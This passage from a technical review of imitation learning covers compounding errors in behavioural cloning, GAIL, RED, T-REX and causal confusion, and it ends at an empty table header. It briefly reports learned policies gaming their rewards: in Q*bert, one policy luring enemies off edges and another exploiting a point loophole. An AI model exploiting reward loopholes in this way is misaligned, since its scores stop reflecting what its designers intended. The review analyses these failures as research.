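Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, with a reward of up to 1 per step, and a clone picks the wrong action with probability 0.001 in any state the expert visits. In the worst case, a single mistake loses all the remaining reward, and the expected loss is about 5. For an episode of 200 steps it is about 19, nearly four times as much, because there are twice as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake loses about twice as much reward. Ross and Bagnell described this quadratic growth.

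Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that no algorithm learning from recordings alone can avoid this quadratic growth if the expert may follow a different rule at every step, as Foster, Block and Misra recount in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). A learner that knows the dynamics or can practise can do better without further help from the expert, because it can find out where its actions lead.

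*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) analyses how much a learner gains from practising in the environment. A moment is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour, like the feature expectations of Abbeel and Ng. The learner plays against an opponent that picks, from a large class, the function whose average differs most between learner and expert. If the learner can practise, the functions can be rewards, and the opponent compares whole trajectories. GAIL fits this description. Without practice, the opponent can only compare the two policies' actions in states the expert visited, using functions that represent the total future reward after an action. Swamy and colleagues put cloning and ValueDICE in this group.

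Let ε be the average mismatch per step that remains after training, on a suitable scale. With T steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by at most

2εT with practice, and 2εT² without.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, these limits are 0.2 and 20.

A 100-step task that starts at the edge of a cliff shows where the extra factor of T comes from. The expert's first step is away from the edge. A learner that steps over it stays at the bottom and loses 1 at every later step. Offline, the opponent's comparison includes only the wrong first action, which is one step in 100, so an average mismatch of 0.001 allows a 10% chance of falling and an expected loss of about 10. With practice, the comparison also includes the 99 steps at the bottom, so the same average mismatch allows only a 0.1% chance of falling and an expected loss of about 0.1.

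This guarantee does not cover RED, even though its learner acts in the environment during training. The bound depends on an adversary that can choose any reward in the class, whereas RED trains the learner on one fixed reward.

Practice makes the learning problem harder, however. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place and the expert always takes the right-most branch. With three actions and ten steps, a learner that matches rewards has to search among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. An offline learner in effect chooses among three branches at each of the expert's ten junctions, 30 options in all.

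Some mistakes also can't be repaired, whichever method is used. Swamy and colleagues call a problem recoverable if the expert could quickly make up for any wrong action. The cliff is not recoverable, and on such problems a fixed rate of wrong actions can reduce the total reward by an amount that grows with T², even if the learner practises or can query the expert. To keep the mismatch at ε, the learner has to make mistakes less often as the task gets longer.

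In their experiments on simulated robots, the difference was smaller than the bounds suggest. They compared cloning with AdRIL, their own practice-based method, on two robots. Cloning reached the best policy on both once it had enough data, but AdRIL needed far fewer demonstrations on HalfCheetah. AdRIL extends SQIL's constant rewards by giving a negative reward to steps from the learner's earlier rounds. It outperformed GAIL on every task they tried.

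### Why cloning often does better than its reputation

Swamy and colleagues' bounds take the mismatch ε as given. Foster and colleagues studied how small ε can be made by learning from the demonstrations, and reached a much more favourable conclusion about behavioural cloning.

Their argument counts episodes instead of steps. Let p be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at least once during an episode. Until the first difference the two follow the same path, so for a deterministic expert p is the same whichever of them is acting. This removes the usual gap between training and acting. If R is the largest possible return and no return is negative, the loss is at most pR. Cloning with the logarithmic loss, the formula given at the start, keeps p small. With probability at least 1 − δ,

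expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, one of which must be the expert's.

A task with ten states and two actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the logarithm is 10.6, so the loss is at most 85R/n. About 850 demonstrations therefore guarantee a loss of no more than 10% of the largest return, regardless of episode length.

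If the policy can use a separate rule at each of 100 steps, the number of policies rises to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the same guarantee requires about 55,700 demonstrations. This is the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues' result, and the requirement now grows with the length of the task because a longer task increases |Π|. Neural-network policies normally use the same weights at every step, so the first calculation is closer to practice. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, far above the handful of demonstrations that is enough on many benchmarks. They are useful for seeing what the requirement depends on, but not for planning how much data to collect.

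If every step carries a reward, R grows in proportion to T, and so does the loss. Swamy and colleagues obtain the same growth with practice. The two results are compatible. In the cliff problem, every demonstration begins at the edge, so 850 demonstrations contain 850 examples of the right first action. A clone that still had a 10% chance of stepping off would have fitted its data very badly.

Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate in general. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses an amount proportional to T/n, even if the dynamics are known and the method can query the expert. Practice can therefore help only by exploiting a particular property of the task or the policy.

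One condition for this favorable result is that the expert must be deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss may fall only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations required again grows with T², but this is also true of interactive methods.

The other condition is that the learner's policy must be able to represent the expert's. If it cannot, the remaining error may again be multiplied by the length of the task. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example of how access to the expert helps. The expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the right response at the second step is simple. An offline learner has to reproduce the complicated rule, while a learner that can query the expert can choose a poor first action and learn how to correct for it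 at the second step.

Foster and colleagues lengthened the episodes of Walker2d and the video game BeamRider while holding the scale of the total reward constant, and the clone's loss did not increase significantly. But they set up conditions that nobody can arrange with a human demonstrator. Each clone had the same network design as its expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert, and for Walker2d they made the expert deterministic.

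### Continuous actions can bring the problem back

The probability p is useless for most robots. If a deterministic expert turns the wheel by 12 degrees and the clone by 12.01, their actions already differ, so p is practically 1 however good the clone is. This gap in the theory can matter a great deal on some tasks. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that a learner can have a small error on the expert's states and yet an error at least about 1.05ᵀ times larger when it acts for T steps. That factor is 11 after 50 steps, 132 after 100 and 17,000 after 200, although the error stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

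The tasks are difficult because the learner does not know the dynamics, even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effect of a small disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems, each with its own expert. Either expert would destabilise the other's system, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Applying no control would be stable in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that does imitate the expert makes one of the two systems unstable, and its small errors grow in that system.

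The theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without environment interaction and offline reinforcement learning that is given the true cost. ValueDICE without interaction is therefore no safer than behavioural cloning. The theorem does not cover GAIL, which interacts with the environment during training, so its training data would show that the system had become unstable.

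An offline learner can also avoid exponential error growth by using a policy the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with random noise that is the same in every state, such as a Gaussian policy of fixed width. It doesn't apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), or to diffusion policies, which generate actions with a diffusion model and can vary their randomness from state to state. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path. But if the dynamics are unstable, errors can grow exponentially under any offline method, whatever kind of policy it uses.

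Simchowitz and colleagues compared several policies on a hard case built from their proof. Ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy drifted less, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further. All of these learned policies did better at first than random actions or no action at all, but they did worse in the end because the system settles down if left alone.

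Walker2d also has continuous actions, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error there, so the exponential bound does not describe every robot. The usual benchmarks are probably too easy to show whether error will grow exponentially on a new task. A simple test is to run the clone for increasingly long episodes and see whether it drifts.

### What randomness in the dynamics changes

If neither the starting state nor the dynamics involve chance, an exact clone never leaves the recorded path, and matching the expert's visits adds little. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for the entropy-regularised problem on which Ho and Ermon based GAIL. For any recorded trajectory and any candidate reward,

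−β log(probability of the recorded actions) = (best achievable value − trajectory's return) + luck.

Here β is the weight on entropy, and the best achievable value includes the entropy bonus. The probability is that of the recorded actions under the best policy for this reward. Luck is the sum, over all steps, of how much better the next state was than the average state that could have followed. Cloning minimises the left-hand side, while inverse reinforcement learning minimises the difference in brackets.

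When the environment involves no chance, inverse reinforcement learning and cloning choose the same policy, provided that cloning considers only policies that some candidate reward would explain. Any statistical advantage of inverse reinforcement learning then comes from this restriction. A reward built from a few well-chosen features rules out most policies, so fewer demonstrations are enough to pick one. A reward network flexible enough to explain any behaviour gives no such advantage, because it rules out no policies.

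Randomness in the environment affects these methods differently. Suppose a few recordings of a driver happen to include an unusual run of green lights. Cloning fits only what the driver did at each light. Inverse reinforcement learning also fits where the car went, so it attributes some of the good luck to the driver's preferences. The luck averages out over many demonstrations but causes errors when there are few. But chance also carries a clone into states that the recordings do not contain, where only practice can help. Random dynamics are therefore a reason both to practise and to collect more demonstrations.

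Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the excess divergence from the expert's trajectories shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning gave a rate of only 1/√n. In theory, therefore, neither inverse reinforcement learning nor copying the expert's actions now has a clear lead in how fast it learns from additional demonstrations.

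### Two comparisons with opposite results

Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared these methods twice and reached opposite conclusions about GAIL. In their 2021 version, moment matching ranked first. GAIL scored 13 on Hopper and −863 on HalfCheetah, and they wrote that GAIL was difficult to apply because adversarial training is unstable.

In the 2023 version, GAIL was the best method overall. The table gives returns with 5 and with 25 demonstrations.

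| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 5,439 / 5,558 | 11,239 / 11,392 | 3,518 / 3,468 | 5,110 / 5,056 |
| PWIL | 3,168 / 5,040 | 10,776 / 10,786 | 3,530 / 3,418 | 3,679 / 3,855 |
| AdRIL | 1,192 / 5,246 | 37 / 11,244 | 3,584 / 3,580 | 169 / 4,963 |
| Cloning | 588 / 4,698 | 52 / 5,551 | 701 / 3,272 | 909 / 4,956 |
| RED | −91 / 284 | −112 / −63 | 2,501 / 324 | 1,052 / 246 |

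Almost everything changed between the two versions. In 2021, Arulkumaran and Lillrank trained the policies with an on-policy algorithm (PPO) in the PyBullet simulator, using demonstrations labelled "medium" and keeping only every 20th step. In 2023, they used an off-policy algorithm (soft actor-critic, or SAC), the MuJoCo simulator and complete expert demonstrations. They also let the tuning procedure choose among many of the published improvements to GAIL, including several rewards and ways of regularising the discriminator. Each method got 30 tuning trials for each number of demonstrations, and the final scores summarise ten training runs. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell which changes improved GAIL's results. The 2023 ranking is the better guide today because it uses the version of GAIL that people would now run.

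Practice has the largest advantage over cloning when demonstrations are scarce. With five demonstrations, GAIL beats cloning by a wide margin on all four robots. With 25, cloning scores nearly as high as GAIL on Walker2D, and on Hopper the difference of about 200 is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The exception is HalfCheetah, where GAIL still scores twice as high. DRIL's advantage over cloning shrank similarly in Petrazzini and Antonelo's car-racing experiments.

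Cloning may perform somewhat better than the table suggests, because it was tested with the same policy network as the other methods, which was designed for SAC. In their critique of ValueDICE, Li and colleagues showed how much this choice of network can hurt a cloned policy's performance.

RED's scores reflect its pairing with an off-policy algorithm more than RED itself. Arulkumaran and Lillrank had successfully trained the original, on-policy versions of RED, DRIL and moment matching in earlier code, but could not make any of the three work off-policy. RED's return on Hopper even fell from 2,501 with five demonstrations to 323 with ten. More data should not lower the return, so the more likely cause is the tuning. They tuned the settings separately for each number of demonstrations and chose those with the highest score on the worst-performing robot, which can lower the score of a robot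 that was doing well.

The 2023 comparison leaves out ValueDICE. It also used demonstrations from a trained policy, so Orsini and colleagues' warning about human demonstrators applies to it too.

### Tuning without the true reward

In their 2023 comparison, Arulkumaran and Lillrank chose settings by the true return, which a real user doesn't have. Each method had between 7 and 18 settings, and GAIL had the most. A ranking obtained this way may therefore overstate how well GAIL would work for a user who has to choose settings without the true return, although published defaults reduce this problem.

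The learned reward can be a badly misleading substitute. Arulkumaran and Lillrank found that it rose during successful training, as they expected, but also in the failed runs of RED, DRIL and moment matching. In those runs, the learner got better at collecting the reward without getting better at the task. Its estimates of future reward were no more informative, because they are based on the same learned reward.

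*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) also distinguishes a reward that trains a policy well from one that can pick the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). The paper suggests dividing the learner's reward by the reward that the same function gives the expert. This cancels the error if the function overrates everything by 30%, but not if it overrates only states that the learner visits and the expert does not, which is the error that matters most for RED.

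*Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021), by Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, is about the problem, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank still listed proxy rewards for evaluation as an open question in 2023. *RACE* (2026) addresses the related task of choosing among a robot policy's checkpoints without running them.

A simpler check for cloning is to set aside some demonstrations and measure the probability the clone assigns to the expert's actions in them. A low probability reveals overfitting, but a high one is weaker evidence that the clone will perform well, because clones in Simchowitz and colleagues' examples have a small error on the expert's states and a huge error when they are run.

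When practice is possible, it is usually safest to measure success directly, even with crude measures such as how far the robot walks before it falls or how often the door ends up open. These measures are often too sparse or incomplete to train on, but good enough to choose between two policies. It is best to use them for a small, fixed number of trials and then test the chosen policy on new trials, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

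### A decision table

The recommendations below are starting points. Whenever there is no expert to query, a well-regularised behavioural clone is worth training first, because it takes little compute and shows how much performance is left to gain.

| Situation | Try | Reason or warning |
|---|---|---|
| The expert can still answer questions | DAgger | It learns the right action in the states that the learner itself reaches |
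| No practice, complete demonstrations, discrete actions | Cloning with the logarithmic loss | The number of demonstrations needed may not depend on the length of the task |
| No practice, continuous actions, long task | Cloning with action chunks or a diffusion policy, and more varied demonstrations | Small errors can grow exponentially; ValueDICE offers no protection |
| No practice, but further recordings of mixed quality | DemoDICE or a relative | The extra data show what happens after a mistake |
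| Practice possible, about five demonstrations or fewer | GAIL with an off-policy learner and a regularised discriminator | Largest measured advantage over cloning; check the reward's bias if episodes vary in length |
| Practice possible, 25 demonstrations or more | Cloning, then AdRIL or GAIL if it falls short | The gap is often small; AdRIL is simpler but has one sensitive setting |
| Practice possible, thinned recordings | GAIL with an off-policy learner | RED and ValueDICE both did badly on such data |
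| Practice possible, nearly deterministic expert, unstable discriminator | RED with an on-policy learner | Its reward stays fixed but ignores how often the expert does things |
| Very random dynamics | Practice if possible, and more demonstrations | A few recordings mix the expert's choices with luck |
| A reward is wanted for a new situation | Inverse reinforcement learning with a restricted reward | GAIL's reward fades as it succeeds, and RED's measures resemblance to the recordings |

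## Checking whether the demonstrations meet the shared assumptions

No method can make up for demonstrations that show the wrong thing. GAIL, RED and ValueDICE all assume that the expert performs the task well, has the same body as the learner and follows one fixed policy. They also assume that the recordings include the expert's actions and cover the situations that matter, and that the learner observes whatever the expert's decisions depended on. Recordings of people are not guaranteed to meet these assumptions, whereas most benchmarks meet nearly all of them by design, because the expert is a trained policy that reads the same sensor values as the learner and controls the same simulated robot.

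### Mistakes in the demonstrations

Distribution matching reproduces whatever the data contain, including mistakes. Suppose a third of the recordings come from a good driver who always takes the first of two actions, and the rest come from poor drivers who choose evenly between the two. The first action then makes up two thirds of the data, and a learner that matches the data perfectly takes the wrong action a third of the time. RED can do worse, because it gives nearly full reward to any mistake that is common enough in the data. The training curves look normal, and the only symptom is that the learner succeeds about as often as the average demonstration, so scoring the demonstrations before training is worthwhile.

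*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee et al., 2019) corrects for mistakes with confidence scores. The score r(x) is the probability that the state-action pair x came from the good policy. If α is the good policy's share of the data, weighting each pair by r(x)/α recovers the good policy's occupancy measure. In the driving example, α is 1/3. The good driver accounts for half of the occurrences of the first action and none of the second, so the scores are 0.5 and 0 and the weights are 1.5 and 0. The first action's weighted share is 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, which is correct because the good driver always takes that action.

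Scoring every pair would be a lot of work, so Wu and colleagues propose two methods that need scores for only part of the data. The first, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then runs GAIL on the weighted data. The second, IC-GAIL, leaves the demonstrations unchanged and adds the poor drivers' behaviour to the learner's side of the comparison. The two mixtures are then equal only if the learner matches the good policy. ValueDICE uses the same idea with its replay data.

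In tests on simulated robots, one optimal and two half-trained policies supplied equal amounts of data, and 20% of the pairs had scores. Both methods beat plain GAIL by a wide margin, though by less on Walker2d. IC-GAIL learned more slowly but came close to the optimal policy on four tasks. Adding random errors to the scores on Ant did little harm. However, the scores came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how well people would score individual actions.

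### Rankings that let the learner do better than the expert

Confidence weighting can only recover a good policy that is already somewhere in the data. Rankings can lead a learner beyond the best demonstration. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns a reward for each state from demonstrations ordered from worst to best. If the learned rewards of two trajectories add up to R₁ and R₂, the probability that the second is better is

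exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

T-REX trains its reward to make the given ranking as probable as possible. If two trajectories have total rewards of 1 and 3, for example, the second has an 88% chance of being better. A reward of zero everywhere, which would make any behaviour optimal, fits a ranking badly because it gives each trajectory in a pair a 50% chance. T-REX then freezes the learned reward and trains a policy on it by ordinary reinforcement learning. If the better demonstrations of a running robot are those that get further, the reward may keep rising beyond the distances demonstrated, and the policy can run further than any of the demonstrations.

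*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for someone to supply the ranking. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then runs it repeatedly, replacing more and more of its actions with random ones. It ranks trajectories with fewer random actions above those with more, then applies T-REX. The table gives the best demonstration's score and the learned policy's average score in the best of three training runs. T-REX and D-REX used different demonstrations.

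| Task | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |
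| Hopper | see text | see text | 1,168 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | see text | see text | 188 | 973 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight video games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks. On the simulated robots, T-REX outperformed its demonstrations on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but on Ant it did worse than the demonstrator when trained on one of the two demonstration sets.

The enormous Q*bert scores are weak evidence of what the demonstrators intended. T-REX's learned reward predicted the true score poorly there, and its policy gained points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration contained. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX's learned reward favoured long games without a decisive winner. GAIL is a weak comparison here because it failed on nearly all the video games. On Hopper, however,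 GAIL scored 2,700 and beat D-REX, although the demonstrations averaged only 1,029. A method that matches the expert should not exceed it by so much. A likely explanation is that GAIL's reward is biased towards staying alive.

The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrator, for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

best possible return − demonstrations' return > e + 2ε / (1 − γ).

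Here ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and e measures how far the trained policy's feature expectations are from those of an optimal policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the guarantee requires the demonstrations to fall short of the best possible return by more than 2. It is therefore easiest to obtain when the demonstrator is poor.

The results with human data are encouraging but limited. Using recordings of novice players ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of five games. In another test, online workers watched pairs of synthetic demonstrations and chose the one they thought was better. Their choices matched the true scores for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

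D-REX also depends on the clone getting steadily worse as noise increases. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this may not hold in more complex tasks, and instead infers how skilled each demonstrator is. For example, in Simchowitz and colleagues' hard case for cloning, random actions eventually did better than the learned policies, so D-REX could have ranked long trajectories in the wrong order.

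Collecting more rankings does not guarantee that the learned reward depends on the right features. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the reward relied on irrelevant features even with many pairwise comparisons.

### Relying on the wrong cue

Cloned policies make the same mistake, known as causal confusion, when they rely on an input that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light alone. When it drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until someone brakes.

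Past actions can mislead a clone in the same way, which is called the copycat problem. Suppose an expert switches between braking and accelerating once every 100 steps. Repeating the previous action is correct 99% of the time on the recordings, but a learner that always does so never switches. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposes a remedy that works entirely offline but requires knowing that the previous action is the misleading input.

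The usual symptom is that an extra input improves predictions on held-out recordings but makes the learner act worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving test in a realistic video game, where some policies also received the car's recent positions. These policies had a lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.83 instead of 0.99), but also a lower distance score (145 instead of 269) and more collisions (6.5 instead of 3.4). De Haan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added the previous action to the inputs in the game Pong.

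Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal explanation. The learner in these tasks can observe every relevant variable, so cloning would find the right rule given enough varied data and a policy class that contains the expert. They attribute the failure to feedback. The learner's actions change its later inputs, so a cue that was reliable in the expert's recordings stops being reliable once the learner acts. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, this time with stronger optimisation and different networks, and cloning performed reasonably well.

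If the policy class can represent the expert, collecting more data is enough for good performance. If it cannot, a simulator is enough as long as the expert sometimes visits every state the learner will reach. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, runs the learner in the simulator to see which states it reaches, then gives extra weight to the expert's recordings from those states. If the learner reaches states the expert never visits, only asking the expert further questions can guarantee good performance.

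For example, suppose a task lasts 100 steps, the error rate after training is 0.001, and the learner visits no state more than ten times as often as the expert. Cloning then makes at most 1 wrong action per episode on average, and ALICE makes at most 0.1 if it estimates the weights accurately. If the expert never visits some states, the limit for cloning rises to 10. These limits are theoretical, and on most standard benchmarks cloning nearly matched the expert, which left ALICE little to improve.

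*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), however, describes a policy component that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its own input. No amount of data removes this shortcut. The paper also notes that each known form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, unless the user can query the expert, as DAgger does.

### When practice helps

Training in the environment corrects causal confusion if the learner's own actions expose the mistake. A driver that brakes only when the brake light is already on soon gets close to an obstacle with the light off. This situation does not appear in the expert's data, so GAIL's discriminator lowers the reward. On Hopper with the previous action added to the state, GAIL overcame the confusion after about 1,500 episodes. It never did better than chance on the Atari games, but this may have little to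 do with misleading inputs, since GAIL often fails on Atari anyway. ValueDICE cannot correct the confusion this way when it trains offline.

De Haan and colleagues' own method needed only tens of episodes on Hopper. It trains one network that can act with any subset of its inputs hidden, tries different subsets in the environment, and keeps the subset with the highest return. This requires a score for each episode, which imitation learning is meant to avoid. The method can instead query the expert in states where the subsets lead to different actions. This took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on Hopper, but the final policies were worse than those chosen by return.

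Practice does not help if the practice environment preserves the misleading pattern. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may locate the cup by looking for the bowl. More practice in that kitchen would not reveal the mistake, because nothing the robot does separates the two objects before it reaches for the cup. Moving the bowl between demonstrations solves the problem. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses varied starting states to decide which inputs to hide, without querying the expert again. On two simple control tasks, its policies performed nearly as well as policies whose misleading inputs had been removed by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to discourage clones from relying on irrelevant parts of an image.

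Practice also cannot supply information that the recordings lack. Suppose a driver pulls over whenever a siren sounds, which happens 1% of the time, and the learner has cameras but no microphone. If nothing in the images reveals the siren, the closest match is to pull over at random 1% of the time. The learner's recorded states and actions then occur in the same proportions as the driver's, and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, but the learner pulls over at the wrong moments. Spencer and colleagues agree with de Haan and colleagues that such a hidden cause is harmful even with unlimited data. The user has to record the missing information or have the demonstrator work with only the learner's sensors.

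### Missing actions and different bodies

Videos of people show how a situation changes but not the muscle forces or motor commands behind the change. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) adapts GAIL to such data. Its method, GAIfO, gives the discriminator pairs of successive states (s, s′) instead of state-action pairs. The learner still has to find actions that produce the expert's transitions, which it does by trial and error.

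When the discriminator receives only states, occupancy measures no longer correspond one-to-one with policies, because several actions can cause the same transition. For example, a robot arm resting against a stop stays where it is whether its motor pushes gently or hard. This does not matter if the user cares only about the effect, but the robot cannot learn to save energy from such a discriminator.

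GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL in the original tests with low-dimensional states, but a later comparison was less favourable. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) tested several methods on five simulated tasks, with 10,000 new starting positions. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, GAIfO averaged 0.66. It matched the expert on Swimmer but scored only 0.23 on HalfCheetah.

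Gavenski and colleagues' method, UfO, averaged 1.02. UfO first trains a model to predict the result of the learner's actions. It then adjusts the policy so that the predicted next state matches the expert's, and repeats both steps as the learner collects more data. A brief adversarial stage with a discriminator follows. On HalfCheetah, the first stage alone reached a return of 9,820 and the full method 9,960, compared with the expert's 9,512, so the discriminator contributed little. Its training was limited to ten epochs because longer training could destroy what the policy had learned. All the experts were trained policies, so the results do not show that UfO can learn from video of people.

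UfO also requires a learner that can physically perform the expert's transitions. If the bodies differ, an exact match may be impossible, and a discriminator can identify the expert by its build or its way of moving. AMP had this problem with low-quality motion transfers.

*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses a more tolerant measure of similarity. Its method, TGE, learns offline from one expert episode without actions and a larger set of recordings that include actions. It trains a diffusion model on stretches of recorded motion and uses the model's internal representation to measure how far each stretch is from the most similar expert stretches. The reward is −log(1 + distance), averaged over those neighbours. Scaled distances of 1 and 3 give −0.69 and −1.39, so the reward still differs between two poor matches whose density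 ratios would both be close to zero.

In one test the expert was a HalfCheetah with half the usual torso, and in another it was an Ant with two disabled legs. The additional recordings came from the standard robots. TGE came close to the expert's performance in both tests. SMODICE, which estimates density ratios, stayed well below the expert on HalfCheetah, and a related method, DILO, failed in both tests. These differences in body are small compared with the difference between a person and a robot.

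TGE's results on a simulated hand were mixed. With human recordings and 30 unlabelled expert trajectories, it scored 101 on opening a door, the best of any method. When data from cloned policies replaced the human recordings, it scored 11, while DILO scored 101. Qu and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt can resemble a successful one at the same stage of the task, so a small distance does not always mean progress.

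### Several experts in one dataset

If several people contribute demonstrations, the occupancy measure of the data is a weighted average of their individual occupancy measures. Take two drivers on the road from the first section, one who stays on road A with probability 0.9 and one who stays with probability 0.5. A learner that matches an equal mixture of their data stays on A with probability 0.80. This is higher than the simple average of 0.70 because the first driver spends more time on A and so contributes more of the data there.

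Unlike that compromise, some are harmful. Suppose two guards patrol a ring of corridors, each starting at a random point, one always walking clockwise and the other anticlockwise. In the combined data, every position is equally common and each direction makes up half of the actions. A guard who chooses a direction by coin flip at every step has the same occupancy measure, so every divergence between the two measures is zero. Yet after 100 steps, this guard is on average only about 8 steps from the start. The coin-flipping policy would score as well as the demonstrations under both GAIL and RED.

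A single expert causes the same problem if its actions depend on something other than the current state, such as which way it was walking. Adding recent actions to the state would solve the guards' problem but risks the copycat problem. Adding a label for the demonstrator or the intended direction is safer.

If the policy is too simple to represent both experts, the choice of divergence matters, as in Ke and colleagues' example of the tree in the road. Suppose one expert passes the tree 2 metres to its left and the other 2 metres to its right, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The learner's policy is a single Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The table gives the divergence for two possible centres of this Gaussian.

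| Divergence | Centred on the tree | Centred on one driver's path |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 7.3 | 15.3 |
| Reverse KL | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Only forward KL, the divergence that behavioural cloning minimises, favours steering into the tree. Jensen-Shannon divergence led to unsafe averaging in Ke and colleagues' experiments, but here it favours one driver's path, as reverse KL does. Even so, training may not reach a good minimum, because none of these divergences pushes a learner centred exactly on the tree to one side rather than the other.

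Choosing one path is safe only if every expert in the dataset is safe, because the learner may choose the worst one. When the user knows which expert produced each demonstration, it is better to keep the experts' data separate, as DexDICE does with its fast and safe experts.

An expert who improves while recording demonstrations also breaks the assumption of a fixed policy. T-REX can use this improvement by treating later demonstrations as better. In tests with demonstrations from a policy still in training, ranking them by time worked about as well as using the true ranking in most cases.

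### Rare situations

A situation that arises in 1% of episodes has a 78% chance of being absent from 25 demonstrations. It takes 299 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once. Thinning the recordings makes these gaps worse, and RED and ValueDICE perform poorly on thinned data.

Recording an emergency once may not be enough either. An emergency that lasts 5 steps out of 1,000 and occurs in 1% of episodes makes up 0.005% of the data. A learner that took the wrong action in all of those steps, but was otherwise identical to the expert, would have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at most 0.00004. The problem would not be noticeable in the discriminator's loss or the average return. If the mistake causes a crash, a learner that practises may discover it from the consequences, but only if the simulator produces the emergency often enough.

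Additional recordings help if they include the actions the expert would have taken. Qu and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled expert trajectories they added to data from a mediocre policy on HalfCheetah. The expert's score was 89.

| Expert trajectories added | SMODICE | TGE |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57 | 93 |
| 30 | 42 | 87 |
| None | 42 | 48 |

TGE performed much better than SMODICE when expert data was scarce, but its advantage nearly disappeared when there was no expert data. A better reward can help identify good actions only if they were recorded. The drop in performance was much smaller on Ant, where TGE still scored 124 without expert trajectories, compared with the expert's 131.

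The remedy is to list the situations that matter, count how often each appears in the data, and stage the missing ones where that is safe. Staging makes emergencies too common in the dataset, so a learner that matched the dataset exactly would learn to enter emergencies more often. Starting some practice episodes from the same emergencies avoids this, because the learner then faces them as often as the expert does. The final test should also include staged emergencies and score each one separately.

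### Assumptions, symptoms and remedies

The remedies in the table have experimental support unless the last column says otherwise.

| Assumption | How it affects each method | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
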